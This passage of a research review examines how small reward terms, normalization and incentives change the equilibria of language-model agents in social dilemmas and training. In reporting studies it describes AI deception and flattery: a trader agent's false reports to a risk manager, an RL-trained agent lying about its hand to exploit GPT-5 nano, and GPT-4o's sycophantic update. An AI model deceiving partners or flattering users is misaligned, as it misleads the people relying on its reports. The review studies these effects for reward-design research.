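The original prompt never stated the player's goal. Huynh and colleagues first replaced the prompt's moral language with neutral wording, then told the player at the start of the prompt that only its own cash payoff mattered. The next table gives the average contribution in units.

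| Model | Zero risk, original prompt | Zero risk, neutral wording | Zero risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

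For Claude Haiku 4.5, stating the goal cut contributions at zero risk from 18.0 to 0.3, while raising the risk from 10% to 90% changed contributions by only 0.4. GPT-5.6 Luna was the only model that moved from a low contribution at low risk to an equal share at high risk. Flat contributions at positive risks do not prove that a model ignored the stakes, because a very risk-averse player might contribute 20 units even at a risk of 10%, but risk aversion cannot explain contributions at zero risk.

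In questions asked outside the game, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified the strategy with the higher expected payoff and adjusted their answers as the risk rose, but their contributions in the game barely changed. A designer who checks that a model can explain an incentive still has to check that the model acts on it.

Bin Tareaf found weak responses to a larger incentive. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. A rejection normally leaves both with nothing, but in one version the responder received 40 points for rejecting, so it should have turned down any offer below 40. Of the twelve models, only the one with reasoning training set its acceptance threshold at 40. Two moved their thresholds part of the way, two moved them in the wrong direction, and three never developed a threshold.

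In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) varied a reward and a penalty for a GPT-4.1 agent that proposed trades to a risk manager. The trader earned *V* for an approved trade and lost *L* if an audit exposed a false report. With audits in 30% of cases, a lie earns 0.7*V* − 0.3*L* on average if every audit catches it, ignoring the cost of writing the report.

| Reward *V* | Penalty *L* | Average gain from lying | Approved trades that broke the rules |
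|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 4 | −0.5 | 0.0% |

Lying was eleven times as profitable in the second row as in the first, but rule-breaking approvals stayed very rare. The form of the message had a much larger effect. Approvals of borderline but permitted trades rose from at most 9% to over 96% when the trader added structured claims that the risk manager could check. Much of this increase follows from the experiment's design, in which the risk manager was told to reject most borderline trades without such claims.

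### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

Stronger changes to the incentives can produce much more cooperation. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, told six language-model agents to maximize their own points in four games:

- a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0
- a traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a price from $2 to $5, both receive the lower price, and the player who named it takes another $2 from the other, so each gains by undercutting
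- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns
- a public goods game for three players, in which contributing costs 1 and gives every player 0.5.

The researchers then added mechanisms that can make cooperation an equilibrium. In the next table, a score of 0 means that agents earned as much as if everyone had defected, and a score of 1 means that they earned as much as if everyone had cooperated. The last column assumes that users gradually switch to the models that earn the most.

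| Mechanism | Average score | Score after users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with the history of the partner and its earlier partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, with the partner's own history only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| A mediator that chooses for agents who delegate to it | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts that set payments between agents | 0.80 | 1.00 |

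Contracts come closest to an auxiliary reward term because they change the payoffs directly. In the prisoner's dilemma, a contract must make a lone defector pay its partner more than 1 for cooperation to be the better choice whatever the other agent does. That threshold is a third of the payoff range, so the success of contracts is not evidence about tiny rewards. The agents wrote and voted on the contracts, and 81% of their proposals for this game made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other agent did.

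In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues set the chance of another round to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and cooperation hardly changed. This may suggest that the agents were insensitive to that chance, but theory does not clearly predict a change. If agents punish a defection forever, cooperation is an equilibrium whenever the chance of another round is at least (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 0.5, and all three values are above that threshold. Comparing 0.4 with 0.6 would be more informative. With reputation, agents cooperated more when further rounds were less likely, the opposite of what the incentive encourages.

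The researchers also tested a stag hunt, in which GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to choose the better equilibrium. Every mechanism except contracts fixed this. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B still had trouble with contracts, perhaps because the added payments made a simple game harder to understand.

### Fines in a shared fishery

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) simulated ten villagers who fish from a lake that holds up to 300 fish and can punish others for taking too much. The researchers varied the fine from 2 to 18 and the growth rate of the fish from 0.2 to 0.8, choosing settings near the boundary between cooperation and collapse. The agents in these tests followed simple programmed rules and were not language models.

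Larger fines generally made the villages last longer when the fish stock grew at a moderate rate, though the gain was not proportional to the fine. In runs with fines of 10 and 14, cooperation lasted longer in villages that kept punishing, while villages that stopped punishing after 15 rounds soon depleted their fish.

The fines are large compared with what villagers can catch. At a growth rate of 0.6, the lake can sustainably supply at most 45 fish per round, or 4.5 per villager, so a fine of 10 is more than a villager can sustainably catch in two rounds. The rule-based villagers start with personal catch limits between 2 and 8, averaging 5. These starting limits typically allow slightly more fishing than the lake can support, so a modest change in enforcement can determine whether the village survives.

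Choosing settings near a boundary is a good way to show that a fine can change the outcome, but it cannot show how often this happens. Similarly, a researcher who studied only stag hunt populations just below the boundary would think a hunting bonus of 0.1 was decisive, although it changes the outcome for only one in forty starting shares.

In the runs with language models, Gupta and colleagues stated the fine in the prompt. They varied the fish's growth rate, the model and the villagers' starting norms, such as preserving the lake or taking the maximum share, but not the fine. With fast-growing fish, the choice of model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival time and the mix of starting norms for 2%. Villages with DeepSeek-R1 often lasted the full 50 rounds, while those with Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o typically lasted about 30.

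A shared written rule prolonged villages' survival more than information about payoffs did. Villages that voted on a rule but could not learn from their neighbours' results survived 27.1 rounds on average. Those that could learn from their neighbours' results but had no shared rule survived 17.6 rounds, and those with neither survived 16.2.

### Different models, group sizes and mixtures

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) placed 625 agents on a grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours. Cooperation differed markedly between the nine models they compared, even though the payoffs were identical. Giving the agents personas, such as a student, made little difference. The prompt also told agents that their neighbours were human, and the researchers report that this had a substantial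 effect.

Agents got 7 each when both cooperated, and a lone defector got 10, but an agent facing a defector got 0 whether it cooperated or defected. When everyone defects, an agent therefore loses nothing by switching to cooperation. The deviation gap is zero, so in theory even a tiny bonus for cooperating would destroy that equilibrium. The researchers used only one set of payoffs, so it is unknown whether these agents would respond to such a bonus.

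In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied larger groups by having models write their strategies as code. Each prompt described the desired attitude with a single word, such as "altruistic" or "selfish". In a public goods game, Claude Haiku 4.5's strategies cooperated 68% of the time when the word favoured the group and 8% when it favoured the individual. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the figures were 39% and 14%.

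The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users with higher payoffs. The next table gives the resulting total reward on a scale from the lowest possible (0%) to the highest (100%).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups do better because some contain only cooperative agents, and those groups earn more than others. Group size also changes the incentive in the public goods game. An agent that contributes 1 gets back 0.5 in a group of 4 but only about 0.03 in a group of 64, so its net loss from contributing nearly doubles. The experiment does not separate this effect from that of group size itself.

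The mix of agents can matter as much as their number. Without copying between users, total reward in the public goods game fell sharply for Claude and GPT-5.4 Mini when the share of group-minded strategies dropped to around 40%. In Huynh and colleagues' collective-risk game, groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target. When one Qwen3-235B agent replaced a Gemini agent, only 11 of 30 groups reached it, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round. A group could fail by falling just 2 units short of 120.

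### Naming conventions and committed minorities

A few agents with fixed behaviour can also move a group to a different equilibrium without any change in rewards. Researchers study this with the naming game, in which agents meet in pairs and try to choose the same word. *Indirect tipping* (2026) describes the possible words as equally valid, so the payoffs do not favour any one convention.

Suppose agents receive a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. Everyone says A except a committed share *c* of the population, which always says B. The other agents receive 1 − *c* on average by saying A and *c* by saying B, so they gain by switching only if *c* exceeds 50%. A bonus of 0.1 for saying B lowers that threshold to 45%. In this example, a bonus of a tenth of the main reward has the same effect as adding 5% of the population to the committed minority.

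Agents with short memories can switch at a much smaller committed share, because some of them happen to meet several committed agents in a row. If each agent uses whichever word most of its last five partners used, a committed share of about 17% is enough to overturn the convention in a large population. According to *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), theoretical models predict a critical share between 10% and 40%, while some observers of real societies report changes driven by minorities as small as 0.3%.

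According to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), language models also form conventions that a committed minority can overturn, but such simulations are still unreliable. Bin Tareaf puts the critical share, the size of minority needed to overturn a convention, at 21–25% in human experiments. He tested committed shares from 10% to 40% in groups of 24 language-model agents, but treats every finding except the formation of conventions as exploratory. Critical shares cannot be converted directly into reward sizes, because a committed agent changes what others observe, while a bonus changes what they earn.

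The order in which a prompt lists the options can act as a tie-break. Bin Tareaf's agents initially saw the ten possible names in the same order, and they agreed quickly because they shared a preference among the names. When each agent saw the names in a different order, agreement took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long with seven of the eight models tested, and agents using the eighth no longer agreed reliably.

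## Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

The effect of a small reward term can build up over many training updates, unlike that of an incentive in a prompt. The speed of this buildup depends on how the training algorithm converts rewards into advantages. Under GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the size of the term's coefficient can make no difference.

### How GRPO rescales rewards

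GRPO has a model attempt the same task several times and scores each attempt against the others. The advantage of attempt *i* is

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − μ)/σ,

where *R*ᵢ is the attempt's reward, μ is the group's average reward and σ is the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure, and the designer adds a shaping reward of at most 0.03 for partial progress. The next table shows three groups of four attempts.

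| Group | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| All fail | 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| All fail, shaping rewards divided by ten | 0, 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| First attempt succeeds | 10, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

Dividing the shaping rewards by ten also divides their standard deviation by ten, so the coefficient cancels. When one of the four attempts succeeds, the standard deviation is about 4.3, and a difference of 0.01 in the shaping reward changes the advantage by 0.002. When all four fail, the same difference changes it by 0.89, nearly 400 times as much.

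Groups in which every attempt fails are common early in training and on hard tasks. In a group of four, all the attempts fail 66% of the time if the model succeeds in 10% of attempts, but only 6% of the time if it succeeds in half. The same problem occurs in groups where every attempt succeeds, such as when a length penalty is applied to answers that are all correct.

Some versions of GRPO subtract the average but don't divide by the standard deviation. The advantages in the first group then range from −0.015 to 0.015, compared with about 7.5 for the successful attempt in the third group. The shaping reward still breaks ties between failed attempts, but its effect is proportional to its coefficient.

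### A prediction bonus that took over training

In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) tested this amplification in 74 preregistered training runs, each with its own settings, and recorded predictions about the results before the runs finished.

Most of the tests used ALFWorld, in which a language model carries out household tasks through text, with at most 50 steps per task. The reward for success was 10. At every step, the model also predicted features of its next observation, such as its location, and a rule scored the prediction between 0 and 1. The added reward was 0.1 times the change in this score since the previous step.

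These changes largely cancel over an episode and add up to at most 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for success. The term resembles potential-based shaping, but the guarantee that shaping preserves the best strategy does not apply, because the score depends on the model's own predictions.

The next table gives success rates over 140 test tasks for a model with 4 billion parameters.

| Training | Success rate |
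|---|---|
| GRPO, no prediction bonus | 42.9% |
| GRPO with the bonus | 0.7% |
| With the bonus, dropping groups in which every attempt fails | 40.7% |
| With the bonus, without dividing by the standard deviation | 52.9% |
| No bonus, without dividing by the standard deviation | 57.9% |

The model collapsed to 1% success or less with each of the coefficients 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. As the formula predicts, the advantages in failed groups were about equally large at all three coefficients, reaching between 7 and 9. Without the division, they stayed near 0.1 and the model did at least as well as ordinary GRPO. The bonus brought no measurable benefit.

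Wang describes a feedback loop that starts when every attempt in a group fails. The attempts then differ mainly in how well the model predicted its observations, so training rewards predictability. The model keeps to familiar situations and succeeds less often, which produces more groups in which every attempt fails. Collapsed models predicted perfectly, used all 50 steps and completed no tasks. The paper's title comes from an old puzzle about why an agent that tries to avoid surprise doesn't stay in a dark room.

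The limit of 0.1 per episode gave no protection because the software compared individual steps rather than whole episodes. It pooled the values from every step of the four attempts, up to 200 in all, and divided them by their standard deviation. Rises and falls in the prediction score cancel in an episode's total, but each one counts separately in this pool. Pooling also allows larger advantages, up to about 14 with 200 values compared with about 1.7 with four.

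The collapse showed hysteresis. One model's success rate rose to 34% by step 25, began to fall around step 45 and was zero from step 85. Removing the bonus early, while success was still rising, prevented the collapse, but gradually lowering the coefficient to zero did not. Switching off the division after a collapse did not reverse it, probably because a model that always fails produces no successful attempts for training to reinforce. In the stag hunt, hysteresis instead arises because hunters stop hunting when too few others hunt.

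Other comparisons help to narrow down the cause:

- Random rewards with the same amount of variation cut success during training from 49.5% to 23.4%, but the model did not collapse. Total failure seems to require a signal that the model can learn to control.
- Three algorithms that don't divide by a group's standard deviation survived the same bonus. Another that does divide by it collapsed.
- Groups of 4, 8 and 16 attempts all led to collapse.
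- In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the bonus cut success from 60.4% to 1.0% in a small catalogue and from 29.2% to 0.5% in a large one. Shopping attempts earn partial scores, so groups rarely tie exactly. The bonus can still dominate when the scores are close together.

The smallest model collapsed first, then the largest, then the middle one, contrary to Wang's prediction that larger models would collapse later. Most comparisons use a single run per setting, and all use Qwen3 models. The difference between almost no success and about 50% is too large to be ordinary variation between runs, but smaller differences in the table, such as 52.9% against 57.9%, are not reliable.

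Wang also used the predictions in a separate training exercise, where the model learned to reproduce the correct prediction text without reward. Average success over three runs rose to 59.5%, compared with 44.1% for ordinary GRPO. But training on shuffled predictions or random words worked at least as well, so the improvement did not come from learning to predict.

### What the result implies for groups of agents

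All of Wang's tasks have a single agent, so they cannot show a group moving from one equilibrium to another. Extending the result to several agents is an inference from the formula, which does not depend on how many agents produced an attempt.

Suppose two agents share a reward of 1 for a correct answer, and the team loses 0.001 for each message. Four failed attempts with one, two, three and four messages receive advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training would push both agents to communicate less. If the task requires communication, they would fail more often, and the penalty would then determine even more of the updates. A penalty of a thousandth of the main reward per message could therefore lead the team to stop communicating. No experiment has tested this case.

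Multi-agent training can omit the division. In *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) train pairs of models on a joint reward and only subtract the group's average. Their writing tasks combine rewards for the relative lengths of two texts, consistent style and the use of transition words. Without the division, the weight on each of these rewards keeps its intended scale even when attempts earn nearly equal rewards.

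### An accidental preference for fewer turns

A training algorithm can also contain an unintended tie-break. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied pairs of agents that solve mathematics problems together. One agent plans and the other carries out the reasoning, alternating until they reach an answer. Both are the same model with different prompts, and their reward depends only on the final answer.

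After training with an existing method called ReMA, the reasoning agent often left its turns blank or copied the planner. To measure each agent's influence, the researchers blocked the model's attention to one step and recorded how much its predictions for the next step changed. Both agents had considerable influence before training, but the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero during training.

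Zhang and colleagues trace this to a division by the number of turns, meant to stop long conversations from dominating the updates. Suppose two of four attempts are correct, one after two turns and the other after six. Both have an advantage of 1, but each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the short attempt and 1/6 in the long one. If the two attempts began the same way, training reinforces the choice that led to the shorter one three times as strongly as the choice that led to the longer one. They prove more generally that the shorter of two equally rewarded paths gets the larger update at a given turn unless the longer path's contribution before the division is larger by at least the ratio of their lengths.

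Attempts with lazy agents took fewer turns early in training, so a preference for fewer turns could favour them. When the planner can solve a problem alone, the team earns the same reward whether the reasoning agent works or copies. Even a slight bias can then determine which it does, as it can when helping doesn't reduce the helper's own reward.

The algorithm favours fewer turns when both paths do better than the rest of the group, but the theorem does not establish that it always favours short conversations. Zhang and colleagues argue that the shorter path also gets a milder penalty when both have negative advantages, but their formula implies the opposite, because dividing a penalty by two leaves a larger penalty than dividing it by six. If short and long attempts are correct equally often, the positive and negative pushes cancel on average.

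The training results are more direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues removed the division by turns, added a bonus for steps that influence later steps, and rewarded the reasoning agent for discarding its earlier work when doing so helped. The next table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics tests.

| Training | 7-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of agents, no training | 50.2% | 55.4% |
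| Pair trained with ReMA | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| Single agent trained with GRPO | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Pair trained with all three changes | 58.4% | 62.5% |

A trained pair of agents did worse than a single trained agent until the researchers made these changes. ReMA's reward fell to zero after about 150 training steps with the smaller model, while the new method remained stable.

Restoring the division by the number of turns lowered accuracy from 62.5% to 55.0% on one test and from 52.3% to 47.9% on another. Removing the influence bonus instead lowered accuracy slightly more, to 52.5% and 45.3%. The division therefore explains only part of the difference, and Zhang and colleagues also report that removing it did not fully eliminate laziness. The first test has only 40 problems, so the drop to 55.0% amounts to three more wrong answers.

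### A shared average for agents with different roles

Agents on a team often act in different situations, and using a single average reward for all of them can distort their updates. In *Dr. MAS*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a team of three agents to answer questions. A verifier decides whether the team needs more evidence, a search agent looks for it, and an answer agent writes the reply. All three receive the same reward for the final answer.

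Suppose four of five attempts succeed without searching, and the fifth searches and fails. The average reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so everything the search agent wrote gets an advantage of (0 − 0.8)/0.4 = −2. That agent acted in only one attempt, so this advantage doesn't distinguish its better searches from its worse ones.

Feng and colleagues show that the average squared size of an agent's update grows roughly in proportion to

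(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²)/σ²,

where μₖ and σₖ are the average and standard deviation over the steps in which agent *k* acted. This factor is 4 for the search agent in the example. Subtracting the wrong average doesn't by itself change which outputs training favours in the long run, because it shifts all of an agent's advantages equally. But it makes the updates larger and noisier, and a few very large updates can change a model's behaviour permanently.

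The proposed remedy is to normalize each agent's rewards with that agent's own average and standard deviation, which brings the factor to 1. The next table shows average accuracy on seven question-answering tests for agents that each have their own 7-billion-parameter model.

| Average | Standard deviation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| shared | shared | 28.0% |
| agent's own | shared | 39.1% |
| shared | agent's own | 42.9% |
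| agent's own | agent's own | 43.8% |

With shared normalization, the team learned not to call its search agent. Feng and colleagues attribute this to unusually large updates, which they also observed in smaller models during training. No auxiliary reward was involved, so a designer who examined only the reward function would not have found the cause.

This was the most extreme result. When the three agents shared one 7-billion-parameter model, separate normalization raised accuracy only from 41.5% to 42.5%. In a mathematics task with two agents, it added between 2 and 5 percentage points. The agents may therefore have stopped searching partly because of an unlucky run and partly because of the normalization, but separate normalization did better on average in every configuration.

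### Training language models in social dilemmas

Ordinary reinforcement learning can lead language models to defect even when they start out fairly cooperative. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models by having each play against itself. One game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the actions renamed A and B. All the models began with rewards above the mutual-defection level and drifted down to it.

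In a second game, two players divide ten coins. Each coin is worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other, and each player knows only a different half of the information that determines who values them more. The players exchange messages and then state how many coins they want. If all the coins go to the player who values them more, the pair earns 100. Trained models told each other the truth and then both demanded all the coins, which splits the coins evenly and earns the pair 55.

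In the prisoner's dilemma, training appears to have led the agents to mutual defection even though a better equilibrium, mutual cooperation, probably existed. The agents used a discount factor of 0.9 per round, well above the 0.5 at which the threat of permanent punishment can sustain cooperation. That threshold assumes a game with no known last round. Piche and colleagues used ten rounds, but found no difference when they made the length random.

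To reach the better one, the researchers used a method called Advantage Alignment, which replaces an agent's advantage in each round with

*A*₁ + βγ*A*₂*S*.

Here *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the current advantages of the agent and its partner, γ is the discount factor, and *S* is the sum of the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds, with older rounds weighted less. The coefficient β sets the weight of the added term.

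With β = 1 and no discounting, an action that lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 1 has *A*₁ = −1 and *A*₂ = 1. If earlier rounds went well for the agent and *S* = 2, the new advantage is −1 + 2 = 1, and training makes helping more likely. If they went badly and *S* = −2, the new advantage is −1 − 2 = −3, and training makes helping less likely. The agent learns to help after its partner has treated it well and to withhold help after being treated badly.

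In the prisoner's dilemma, models trained this way learned tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last action. In the coin game, six of eight training runs reached high joint rewards. New agents trained against the agents from these six runs learned to cooperate because they could not profit from exploiting them. By contrast, an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning in a single run against the commercial model GPT-5 nano learned to exploit it, sometimes by lying about its hand.

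Agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards also learned to cooperate, but they kept cooperating with partners that took everything. Advantage Alignment avoided this weakness because its effect depends on how earlier rounds went.

Piche and colleagues make large changes to the training signal. They set β to 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 in the coin game, which can give the partner's advantage as much weight as the agent's own or more. They report only one value per game, so the experiments do not show how large β must be for the agents to switch equilibria, or whether a much smaller value would be enough.

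### Choosing what to reward

The choice of reward signal can matter more than its size when winning depends on many decisions by several players. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained models to play games in which some players have secret roles. Rewarding only wins led to unstable learning. In Werewolf, average reward reached about 0.88 during training but ended at 0.38.

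When the reward instead measured how well a model identified other players' teams in the game Avalon, one model's accuracy rose from about 55% to 78%. Changing how the reward counted mistakes could also make a model better at detecting evil players but worse at recognizing good ones. In the tests of winning, the researchers trained only one player and kept the others fixed, so the results show what a single model learns rather than which equilibrium a group reaches.

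### Making contribution the only equilibrium

A designer can also change the rewards so much that the bad equilibrium disappears. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, arranged three language models in a sequence. Each model receives the earlier answers and writes its own, and the last answer counts as the team's. Effort takes computation, so a model might do less and rely on the others.

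The reward for model *i* is

−cost + (ρ/*n*)*C* − *P* (only if *C* < *B*) + γ*cᵢC*/*B*.

In this formula, *n* is the number of models, *cᵢ* is the quality score of model *i*'s answer, *C* is the score of the final answer, and *B* is the score the team must reach. Each model gets a share of the return on the final answer and pays a penalty *P* if the team falls short. The last term is an added cooperation bonus that grows with both the model's own score and the team's. Its coefficient γ is not a discount factor here.

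Liang and colleagues prove that if ρ, γ and *P* are large enough, there is only one equilibrium in which every model also responds optimally to whatever came before it. In that equilibrium, all the models contribute and the team reaches its target.

The required rewards are large. One condition is that ρ/*n* exceeds the cost of raising a model's score by one unit, even at the highest score. For the last model, whose score is the team's score, this condition alone makes full effort worthwhile without a cooperation bonus. The designer has therefore already removed much of the usual temptation to free-ride.

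The penalty must also be large. Suppose scores range from 0.2 to 1, the target is 0.8, and an extra unit of score costs at most 0.5. With three models, ρ must exceed 1.5. If the designer chooses ρ = 1.8 and γ = 0.5, the theorem requires a penalty of more than

(0.5 + 0.5 × 1/0.8 + 0.6) × (1 − 0.2) = 1.38.

That is more than twice the 0.6 that each model receives as its share of a perfect final answer.

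In the experiments, each model had a separate controller, trained by reinforcement learning, that chose the model's settings for generating text. With the full scheme, three different models answered 93% of grade-school mathematics problems correctly when each saw only the previous answer, and 96% when each saw all earlier answers. Without the scheme, the figures were 79% and 77%. The comparison removes the whole scheme, so it does not show how much the cooperation bonus contributed. Higher accuracy also does not prove that the models reached the predicted equilibrium.

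### An added reward in a deployed model

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said this signal was often useful but that the changes had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A user may like a flattering reply at the time even if it gives them bad advice.

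The case shows that an added reward can contribute to a harmful change in a widely used product, even when its signal contains useful information. It is weaker evidence about small coefficients, because OpenAI attributes the problem to several changes together. Outsiders have neither the coefficient nor a comparison model trained without the added reward, so they cannot tell how large the term was or how much it contributed. The case also concerns a single model learning from its users' ratings, so the shift towards flattery was not a move between equilibria of a group of learning agents.

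## Checking a reward design by analysis

Before starting large training runs, a designer can calculate which equilibria a reward design creates and how easily each one disappears. The designer needs the reward code, a simulator and a modest number of playthroughs. The least demanding steps come first because they reduce what the later ones have to cover.

### List everything that reaches the training update

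The list should include quantities set in the learning algorithm's settings instead of the reward function, such as an entropy bonus. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) adds this bonus to the payoff. At every step, an agent gets −λ log π(*a*) on top of its reward, where π(*a*) is the probability with which it chose its action and λ is the coefficient. With λ at 0.01, an action that the agent takes 1% of the time earns an extra 0.046.

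Freihaut and Ramponi use the bonus to give a game a single equilibrium, but a small coefficient may not achieve this. In the stag hunt, hunting and foraging both remain stable up to a coefficient of about 0.279.

Time and length penalties need to be converted into totals, because a deviation gap is a difference in total reward over a whole game. Suppose a term changes the reward for each step by at most ε, and the discount factor is γ. A bound by Freihaut and Ramponi implies that an agent at an equilibrium of the original game can gain at most 2ε/(1 − γ) by deviating in the new one. Half of this bound accounts for changes along the path the agent leaves, and half for changes along the path it takes instead. With γ at 0.99, a term of 0.001 per step can create an incentive to deviate of up to 0.2.

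Normalization adds no payoff of its own, but it can cancel the coefficient on a reward term, as it does in GRPO when every attempt in a group fails. The designer should therefore also note which attempts the algorithm groups together.

### Test each term for the potential-based form

Potential-based terms don't affect deviation gaps, so the designer can drop them from the gap calculations, though not from later simulations.

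*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) gives a test that needs no training. The designer takes two paths of two steps each, with the same start and end, and sums the added reward term along each path, discounting the second step. If the term is potential-based, the two sums are equal.

The next table applies the test to an agent that can reach an exit through a left or a right room, with γ = 0.9. The potentials are 1 at the start, 2 in the left room, 0 in the right room and 3 at the exit.

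| Added term | Sum through the left room | Sum through the right room |
|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| The same without the discount factor | 1.90 | 1.70 |
| Bonus of 0.1 for entering the left room | 0.10 | 0 |
| Penalty of 0.01 per step | −0.019 | −0.019 |

The time penalty passes here only because both paths have the same length. Jenner and colleagues treat the end of an episode as a state that repeats forever, so paths of different lengths can also be compared. An agent that finishes at once loses 0.01, and one that takes an extra step before finishing loses 0.019. Because these losses differ, the penalty fails this second comparison and can change the equilibria of a game that agents can end early.

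One failed comparison proves that a term is not potential-based. Passing every comparison proves that it is, but only if any two steps out of the same state can lead to a common state one step later. In a large environment the designer can check only a sample of paths, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure.

Jenner and colleagues also prove that any reward splits into a potential-based part and a remainder, and only the remainder can affect the gaps. Without discounting, the remainder of the left-room bonus is 0.025 on each step through the left room and −0.025 on each step through the right. The per-step values are smaller than 0.1, but the two routes still differ by 0.1 in total, so the designer should add up the remainder over whole routes.

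### Estimate a small game from play

Most environments are too complex for a designer to write down their payoffs, so empirical game-theoretic analysis estimates them with a simulator. The designer picks a few typical strategies, such as hand-written rules or saved versions of trained agents, simulates each combination many times, and averages what each agent earns. The averages form a payoff table, which the designer can use to find the game's equilibria.

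Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, illustrate the method with three bidders who compete for three goods, one good at a time. Each bids 30%, 50% or 70% of what the next good would add to the value of its winnings. They simulated each distinct combination of these percentages 10,000 times. When all three bid 30%, each earns 51.5. A bidder that switches alone earns 44.2 at 50% and 28.9 at 70%. Everyone bidding 30% is therefore an equilibrium, with an estimated gap of 7.3 between staying at 30% and the best switch. It is the only pure equilibrium in the table.

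The designer should record each auxiliary signal separately from the main reward. The payoff at any coefficient is then the average main reward plus the coefficient times the average signal, so the designer can calculate every gap, with and without the term, from one batch of simulations. In the auction, a bonus for bidding 50% would have to exceed 7.3 per game to destroy the equilibrium.

An early application tested whether a penalty could fix a badly designed trading competition in which agents bought far too many supplies. In this 2006 study, which Wellman and colleagues describe, Vorobeychik and colleagues estimated and solved the game at several levels of storage cost. Higher costs reduced the purchases, but no level that the researchers considered reasonable eliminated the excess.

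A check of a reward design has to cover other equilibria besides the one the designer wants. Freihaut and Ramponi give two sets of payoffs for a stag hunt. In both, joint hunting is an equilibrium in which each agent gets 2. In the first, both agents get 0 if only one hunts and −1 if both forage, so joint hunting is the only equilibrium. In the second, a lone forager gets 2, a lone hunter gets −1, and both agents get −10 if both forage. This adds two equilibria in which one agent hunts and the other forages.

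### Compare each gap with the term and the estimation error

The designer should flag every tie, and every equilibrium whose gap is smaller than the added term or the possible error in the gap. Suppose two agents each use strategy A or B, and simulation gives these estimates, each accurate to within 0.2.

| Agent's strategy | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 1.7 | 1.5 |

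Both agents playing A looks like an equilibrium with a gap of 0.3. But if each payoff estimate can be off by 0.2, the true payoffs could be 1.8 for staying and 1.9 for leaving, which would make leaving better by 0.1. Together, the two errors can shift the gap by 0.4. This is also why an equilibrium is guaranteed to survive arbitrary payoff changes only if each change is less than half its gap.

| Added term | Estimated gap | Possible true gap |
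|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.7 |
| Bonus of 0.1 for B | 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
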